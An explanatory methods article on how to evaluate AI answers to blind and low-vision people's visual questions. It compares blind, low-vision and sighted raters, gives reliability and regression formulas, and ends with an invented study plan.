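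Testing a model's relevance judgements requires ratings from blind and low-vision (BLV) people, because even a model that ignores the image may not know what they want. Several BLV people would have to rate the same AI answers, scoring plausibility and relevance separately. The answers should include believable errors and justified refusals to answer. The evaluator could then check whether the model predicts the ratings of BLV people whose data wasn't used to develop it, and whether it predicts them better than sighted people who haven't seen the image. The comparison should cover average ratings as well as correlations.

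None of the existing datasets is sufficient. Huh and colleagues' study apparently had only one rating per answer in each condition, the 2022 Wikipedia study used human-written descriptions, and the lecture study collected preferences between descriptions from only four BLV raters.

The low agreement in the lecture study gives a rough idea of how many raters such a test might need. If a single rater's reliability is ρ, the reliability of the average of k raters' scores is kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). If we take the study's alpha of 0.14 as ρ, four raters give a reliability of 0.39, and reaching 0.8 takes about 25. Easier material or clearer questions would reduce that number.

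Adding raters helps only if their disagreement is mostly noise. If they have different tastes, the average doesn't describe any one of them, and a useful simulation would have to predict what each person wants. Predicting Rater 2's choices, which the models did only slightly better than chance, would then be a better test than predicting the average of all four raters.

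## Choosing raters and questions for an evaluation

No single group of raters can judge every criterion. Whoever designs an evaluation has to decide which raters judge which criteria, whether those raters see the photograph, and whose questions the AI answers.

### Who should judge each criterion

| Criterion | Who should rate it | What they should have |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People who can see the relevant detail | The photograph |
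| Plausibility | BLV people | The question and answer |
| Relevance | BLV people | The question, the answer and a note of what the asker wanted |
| Helpfulness | BLV people | The same, and later the truth |
| Fluency | Either group | The answer |

Raters who can see the photograph should check correctness, as the sighted experts did for Do and colleagues. About three should check each answer, because they may disagree. Long answers are easier to check one statement at a time. If an answer names the right soup but gives the wrong cooking time, a single score does not show which part was wrong. Raters also have to look up background facts, such as where a dish comes from.

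Relevance and helpfulness depend on what a blind or low-vision asker needs, so blind and low-vision people should judge them. Giving these raters a sentence about the asker's purpose would help, because someone sorting laundry and someone choosing a tie for a funeral can both ask "What colour is this?" and need different answers.

Helpfulness also depends partly on whether the answer is true. One solution is to collect the helpfulness rating twice. BLV raters first score each answer as they hear it, which measures how helpful it seems. At the end of the study, they learn whether the answer was true and score it again, giving a measure of its actual helpfulness.

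Either group can judge fluency, but some raters should listen with a screen reader, which may mispronounce symbols that look fine on a page.

### Counting false answers that people believe

An evaluator should report both plausibility and correctness for each answer, because separate averages don't show how many false answers raters believed. Suppose BLV raters believe 80% of a system's answers and sighted checkers find that 70% are true. The share of answers that are both false and believed could then be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In general, if b is the share believed and t is the share true, this share is between b − t (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of b and 1 − t.

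| Out of 100 answers | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True and believed | 70 | 50 |
| True but not believed | 0 | 20 |
| False but believed | 10 | 30 |
| False and not believed | 20 | 0 |

These two invented systems have the same average plausibility and the same correctness, but B misleads its users three times as often as A.

This table is needed because plausibility may not follow correctness closely. Venugopalan and colleagues had an AI judge score the accuracy of video narration against the video. Its scores correlated at 0.24 with blind and low-vision listeners' accuracy ratings, but with 28 ratings this could easily be chance. The judge may also have made mistakes, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no reason to use one measure in place of the other.

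### Using questions that people really asked

The questions should come from blind and low-vision (BLV) people who wanted to know the answers. This avoids the priming that occurs when people write questions while looking at the image. It also gives the evaluator a partial check on relevance, since a description that answers someone's real question includes something that person wanted to know.

Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People*, used recorded questions to evaluate image descriptions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro describe each of a set of VizWiz-LF photographs twice, once from the photograph alone and once with four questions that earlier users had asked about similar photographs. The model was not shown the question the user had asked about the photograph itself. The researchers then judged whether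 each description answered that question.

Across 92 photographs, descriptions written with earlier users' questions were accurate in 76.1% of cases, compared with 63.0% for those written without them. In 14 cases (15.2%), only the description written with earlier users' questions answered the hidden question. One such question was "What kind of pop is in this can?", and the description identified the drink as Nestea iced tea.

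The three researchers who judged the descriptions also preferred the one written using earlier questions in 54.3% of cases, the other in 20.7%, and neither in 25.0%. These preferences are weaker evidence than the match with the hidden question, because the researchers could check whether a description contained the sodium content, for example, more reliably than they could guess what the asker would have liked. When neither description answered the question, they gave credit for explaining problems with the photograph.

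This method also has limits. A recorded question shows one thing the asker wanted, but not everything they would have found useful. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues point out that most current models were probably trained on the 2018 VizWiz data. VizWiz questions also differ from the ones people ask after hearing an automatic description. New evaluations therefore need recent questions, collected with consent, and should keep the unanswerable ones. Askers could also note what they wanted to do with the answer, which VizWiz doesn't record.

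### A model for the ratings

With ratings from several groups, the evaluator can estimate how much the image matters and how much the kind of rater matters. Everyone has to answer the same question, such as "How likely is this answer to be correct?", including the raters who can see the photograph. (In the study by Huh and colleagues, those raters scored correctness instead.)

Let B be 1 for a blind rater and 0 for a sighted one. Let P be 1 if the rater sees the photograph, and let T be 1 if the answer is true. The rating that rater j gives to answer i is then:

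y = β₀ + β₁B + β₂P + β₃T + β₄(B × T) + β₅(P × T) + uⱼ + vᵢ + e

The term uⱼ is how generously rater j scores overall, vᵢ is whatever makes answer i more or less believable than others like it, and e is the remaining noise. Without uⱼ and vᵢ, the analysis would treat 60 ratings from one generous person as ratings from 60 people. Kreiss and colleagues included both terms when they analysed BLV people's ratings of image descriptions. They found that a description's relevance to the article and how well it helped people imagine the image predicted its overall rating about equally strongly (coefficients of 0.44 and 0.42).

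Suppose the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Raters | False answers | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted, without the photograph | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Blind, without the photograph | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Sighted, with the photograph | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The coefficients follow by subtraction:

- β₁ = 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10. Blind raters find false answers somewhat more believable than sighted raters who have the same information.
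- β₂ = 0.15 − 0.65 = −0.50. Seeing the photograph greatly lowers sighted raters' belief in false answers.
- β₃ = 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10. Sighted raters without the photograph can barely tell true answers from false ones.
- β₄ = (0.80 − 0.75) − 0.10 = −0.05. Blind raters are slightly worse at it.
- β₅ = (0.90 − 0.15) − 0.10 = 0.65. The photograph makes sighted raters much better at it.

If the analysis left out T, it would average the photograph's effect over true and false answers. With equal numbers of each, the photograph would appear to lower ratings by about 0.18, which is not its effect on either kind of answer.

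Separate checkers should set the values of T. If the sighted raters with the photograph also decided which answers were true, their ratings would agree with T partly because they had set it. The same model works for relevance, where β₅ would show whether seeing that a detail is false makes people call it irrelevant. A fuller model would let raters differ in how strongly they respond to true and false answers. For a short scale, ordinal regression is safer because it doesn't assume that the steps between ratings are equal.

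Such a study needs many ratings. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used simulations to estimate how small a difference between systems typical evaluations of AI-written text could detect. A common design, with three raters and 100 items, would probably miss differences smaller than about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper recommends more raters per item.

The best way to divide items among raters depends on the aim. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found that, for a fixed number of judgements, a comparison of systems has more statistical power when each rater judges a different set of documents. But if only one person rates each answer, the evaluator can't measure how much raters disagree. An evaluator who wants to test a proxy therefore has to accept some overlap between raters' sets.

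### Blind raters who have seen the photograph

The model has no B × P term because estimating it would require ratings from blind people who had seen the photograph. The evaluator therefore can't tell whether seeing the photograph would change blind people's ratings as much as it changes sighted people's.

This also limits what she can conclude about the gap between the groups. In the invented table, blind raters score false answers 0.60 higher than sighted raters who see the photograph. She can split this into 0.50 for the photograph, measured among sighted people, and 0.10 for the kind of rater, measured without the photograph. She can't split it in the other order, because that would require comparing blind and sighted people who have both seen the photograph, so it would be wrong to describe 0.10 as the effect of blindness in general.

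Blind raters who are given a caption, as in Huh and colleagues' study, still can't check an answer against the image itself. A caption that says "a can on a counter" doesn't help anyone check an expiry date. A caption that included the date would let raters check the answer, but only against another text that they would have to trust.

Captions are still worth studying as a separate condition, provided that sighted raters who don't see the photograph are also given them. The evaluator can then compare blind and sighted raters, with and without captions, to estimate whether a caption affects the two groups differently.

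Low-vision raters can provide some of the missing information. *Focus Where It Counts* (2026) recruited four men with low vision to pick the most important objects in photographs. All had visual acuity of 20/400 or better, so they could see from 20 feet at least what a person with standard vision can see from 400. They could explore the images by eye and complete the online survey on their own.

An evaluator could compare the ratings that people with low vision give with and without the photograph. The results would apply to people with similar sight but not to people with none, so she should analyse this group separately. She should record each person's acuity and visual field, and let them enlarge the picture as they would at home. After each answer, she should ask whether they could see the detail in question, because someone may be able to confirm that a shirt is red but not read its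 washing label.

### Testing whether sighted raters can stand in

Correlation is the usual starting point for testing a proxy, once the evaluator has corrected it for noisy ratings. If the observed correlation is 0.50 and the reliabilities are 0.6 for BLV raters and 0.8 for sighted raters, the corrected correlation is:

0.50 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.72

The reliabilities given here are for an answer's average rating. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses a standard measure of this reliability, the intraclass correlation ICC(1,k), where k is the number of ratings per answer. It equals 1 − W/V, where W is the average variance among ratings of the same answer and V is k times the variance of the answers' average ratings. The reliability is 0.6 if V is 2.5 times W, and 0.8 if V is five times W.

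Evaluations are much more reliable with more ratings per answer. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe places looked in images and often disagreed. With one rating per image, even a perfect predictor of the underlying opinion could reach a correlation of only about 0.37 with the ratings. With ten ratings per image, it could reach 0.78.

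The corrected figure is less certain than the original one. If s is the standard error of the observed correlation r, and s₁ and s₂ are those of the reliabilities R₁ and R₂, *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives the squared standard error of the corrected correlation as:

s² / (R₁R₂) + ¼ × r² / (R₁R₂) × (s₁²/R₁² + s₂²/R₂²)

With 100 answers, plausible values for s, s₁ and s₂ are 0.075, 0.06 and 0.03. These give a standard error of 0.11 and a 95% interval around 0.72 of about 0.50 to 0.95, so sighted raters could be a mediocre proxy or an excellent one. The formula also assumes that the three estimates are independent, which is only roughly true when they come from the same answers. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) offers a more conservative method for small samples, with free software. The procedure in *Measured or Real?* (2026) makes no correction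 if a test can't distinguish one of the reliabilities from zero. This is sensible, because dividing by a number close to zero can make almost any correlation large.

Correlation ignores differences in average ratings, so the evaluator should also compare the groups' averages, separately for true and false answers, and check whether both groups rank the systems in the same order.

Sighted and BLV raters can rank systems differently even when their ratings correlate almost perfectly. Suppose BLV raters give systems A and B averages of 2.4 and 2.5, while sighted raters give them 2.5 and 2.4. If the answers within each system have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the groups otherwise agree completely, the correlation across all the answers is (0.36 − 0.0025) / (0.36 + 0.0025) = 0.99. A developer who relied on the sighted raters would still release A, the system that BLV raters scored lower.

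A more direct test is to replace a BLV rater with the proxy and see what happens. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, designed such a test for language models, but nothing in its procedure requires the candidate to be a model. For sighted raters it would work like this:

1. Draw a random sample of the answers, allowing repeats, and draw three BLV ratings of each.
2. Measure agreement among the three ratings with Krippendorff's alpha.
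3. Swap one of the three for a sighted rating and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The proxy passes if, in at least 95% of the repeats, the swap lowers agreement by less than a set margin.

The recommended margin is a tenth of the disagreement among the original raters. If BLV raters have an alpha of 0.40, the margin is 0.1 × (1 − 0.40) = 0.06, so agreement has to stay above 0.34 when a sighted rating is included. A rater who scores everything one point too high lowers agreement, so this test catches some problems that correlation misses. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough. An earlier version, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), required every rater to rate every item. This test doesn't, which helps when each BLV rater has time for only a few dozen answers.

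The test is unreliable if the BLV raters hardly agree with each other. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1. The four BLV raters in the lecture study by Psychias and Gao had an alpha of 0.14, so their ratings couldn't justify replacing them with a proxy. A proxy that follows the majority can also pass while misrepresenting a minority. If there are enough raters, the evaluator should run the test separately for groups such as people blind from birth and people with low vision.

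### Recruitment, forms and order

Kreiss and colleagues recruited their 16 blind and low-vision participants through email lists. They explained that the crowdsourcing platforms researchers use to find large samples are inaccessible to blind workers. Each participant received $75, or $30 to $50 an hour for most. The four raters in the lecture study each judged 400 pairs without pay. Few people can volunteer that much time, and those who do may not be typical.

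Testing the form before the study is essential. Kreiss and colleagues did this and chose five-point scales partly because accessible tools such as Google Forms support them better than some alternatives. Psychias and Gao built their own form with their university's equality, diversity and inclusion office, and several of its features are worth copying:

- It is a single file that works offline and saves answers as the rater goes along.
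- No audio starts by itself, and the full text of every clip is on the page for people who prefer to read with their own screen reader.
- Every action has a one-key shortcut and an alternative that uses the Alt key, because screen readers often intercept single keys before they reach the page.
- Raters can choose "equally good, or I cannot tell".

Raters should be able to set the speed of the voice and replay an answer. The form should also record how long they spend on each answer.

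The order of the answers can also affect ratings. Kreiss and colleagues randomised the order of items and questions, and Venugopalan and colleagues balanced which version of the narration came first. For visual questions, no rater should hear two answers to the same question during the rating task, because a conflict between them could reveal an error. Each sighted rater should see the photographs for all items or for none, to limit the photographs' priming effect.

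### Planting false answers

Real systems may not produce enough believable errors to study, so the evaluator can create some by changing one detail in a correct answer, such as a flavour or a date. Half the raters hear the true version and half hear the false one. Any difference in their ratings should come from the changed detail, because the answers are otherwise identical.

The consent form should state that some answers will be wrong and that nobody should act on any of them. This warning may make raters more suspicious than they would be at home, so the study may underestimate how often people believe false answers. Afterwards, the evaluator should give each rater an accessible list of the false answers they heard, with corrections, and ask what made any of them convincing. The evaluator should never plant errors in answers about a rater's own belongings, because someone might take medicine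 based on a false answer before the debriefing.

### The case for sighted raters

Sighted raters are much cheaper than BLV raters. Kreiss and colleagues paid each sighted rater $6.15 and each BLV participant $75 to rate the same number of descriptions, or about $0.36 and $4.41 per description, although the BLV participants also answered open-ended questions. Sighted raters are also easier to find in large numbers. Kim and colleagues, who studied descriptions for pedestrians, add that collecting large amounts of feedback from BLV people in real time would raise safety concerns. Any evaluation also needs people who can check answers against the photograph.

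The last argument is decisive for correctness. For relevance and helpfulness, the argument from cost is weaker because more raters reduce noise but not bias. If the sighted average differs from the BLV average by b, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of an average of n sighted ratings is √(b² + σ²/n). Suppose b is 0.2 and σ is 0.5. The error then stays above 0.2 however many sighted ratings are collected, while seven BLV ratings reduce it to 0.5/√7 = 0.19. If b were only 0.02, it would take 625 BLV ratings to reduce the error to 0.02, the limit for sighted ratings. Whether sighted raters are better value therefore depends on b, and measuring b requires BLV raters.

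An evaluator can also combine sighted and BLV ratings. Sighted people rate all the answers, BLV people rate a random sample of them, and the average difference on that sample is used to correct the sighted average. The benefit depends on how strongly the two groups' scores correlate. If both groups' scores vary equally and have a correlation of r, the difference between them has 2(1 − r) times the variance of the BLV scores. At a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 60% lower. At 0.5, about what Kreiss and colleagues found for overall quality, the variance is the same, so the sighted ratings don't make the estimate more precise. Giving the sighted scores less weight would reduce the variance by at most a quarter at that correlation.

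Blind and low-vision (BLV) raters are hard to recruit partly because, as *NaviNote* (2026) points out, most crowdsourcing systems treat BLV people as requesters of help, not as contributors. A standing panel with an accessible form would cost more to set up than a single study, but later evaluations could reuse it.

### An invented plan

Suppose a team wants to compare two systems and find out whether sighted people could rate relevance in future. The numbers in this plan are invented.

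The team collects 120 recent visual questions from BLV users, each with a note of its purpose. Forty of the questions can't be answered from their photographs. Both systems answer every question, which gives 240 answers. The team adds 30 questions with clear photographs and writes a true and a false answer to each, making 300 answers in total.

| Group | Photograph | Raters | Answers each | Total | Per answer |
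|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | No | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 6 |
| Sighted | No | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 6 |
| Sighted | Yes | 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 6 |
| Low vision | For half the answers | 10 | 60 | 600 | 2 |
| Sighted checkers | Yes | 3 | 300 | 900 | 3 |

The checkers decide only whether each answer is true. The other raters judge plausibility, relevance, helpfulness and fluency. Each of them gets 24 answers from each system and 12 planted answers, six of which are false. None of them gets two answers to the same question. Low-vision raters rate the half without photographs first. Ten people are too few for precise estimates, but enough to notice a large effect.

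Paying everyone $40 an hour costs $10,800 if the 40 blind and low-vision raters need three hours each, the other sighted raters two, and the checkers ten. The blind and low-vision raters account for $4,800 of this.

Suppose a single rating has a reliability of 0.2 among blind raters and 0.4 among sighted raters without the photograph. Averages of six ratings then have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the blind group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 between the systems. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores that people differ in which system's style they like, so the team should simulate the study before recruiting.

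The team also decides in advance what would count as success. Sighted raters without the photograph may take over relevance only if they meet three conditions:

- The 95% interval for the corrected correlation lies entirely above 0.7.
- Their average for each system is within 0.05 of the blind raters' average, for true and false answers separately.
- They put the two systems in the same order.

If the observed correlation for relevance across the systems' 240 answers is 0.50, the corrected correlation is 0.72, with an interval from about 0.58 to 0.87. The sighted raters do not meet the first condition, so the team keeps blind and low-vision (BLV) raters for relevance and sighted checkers for correctness.
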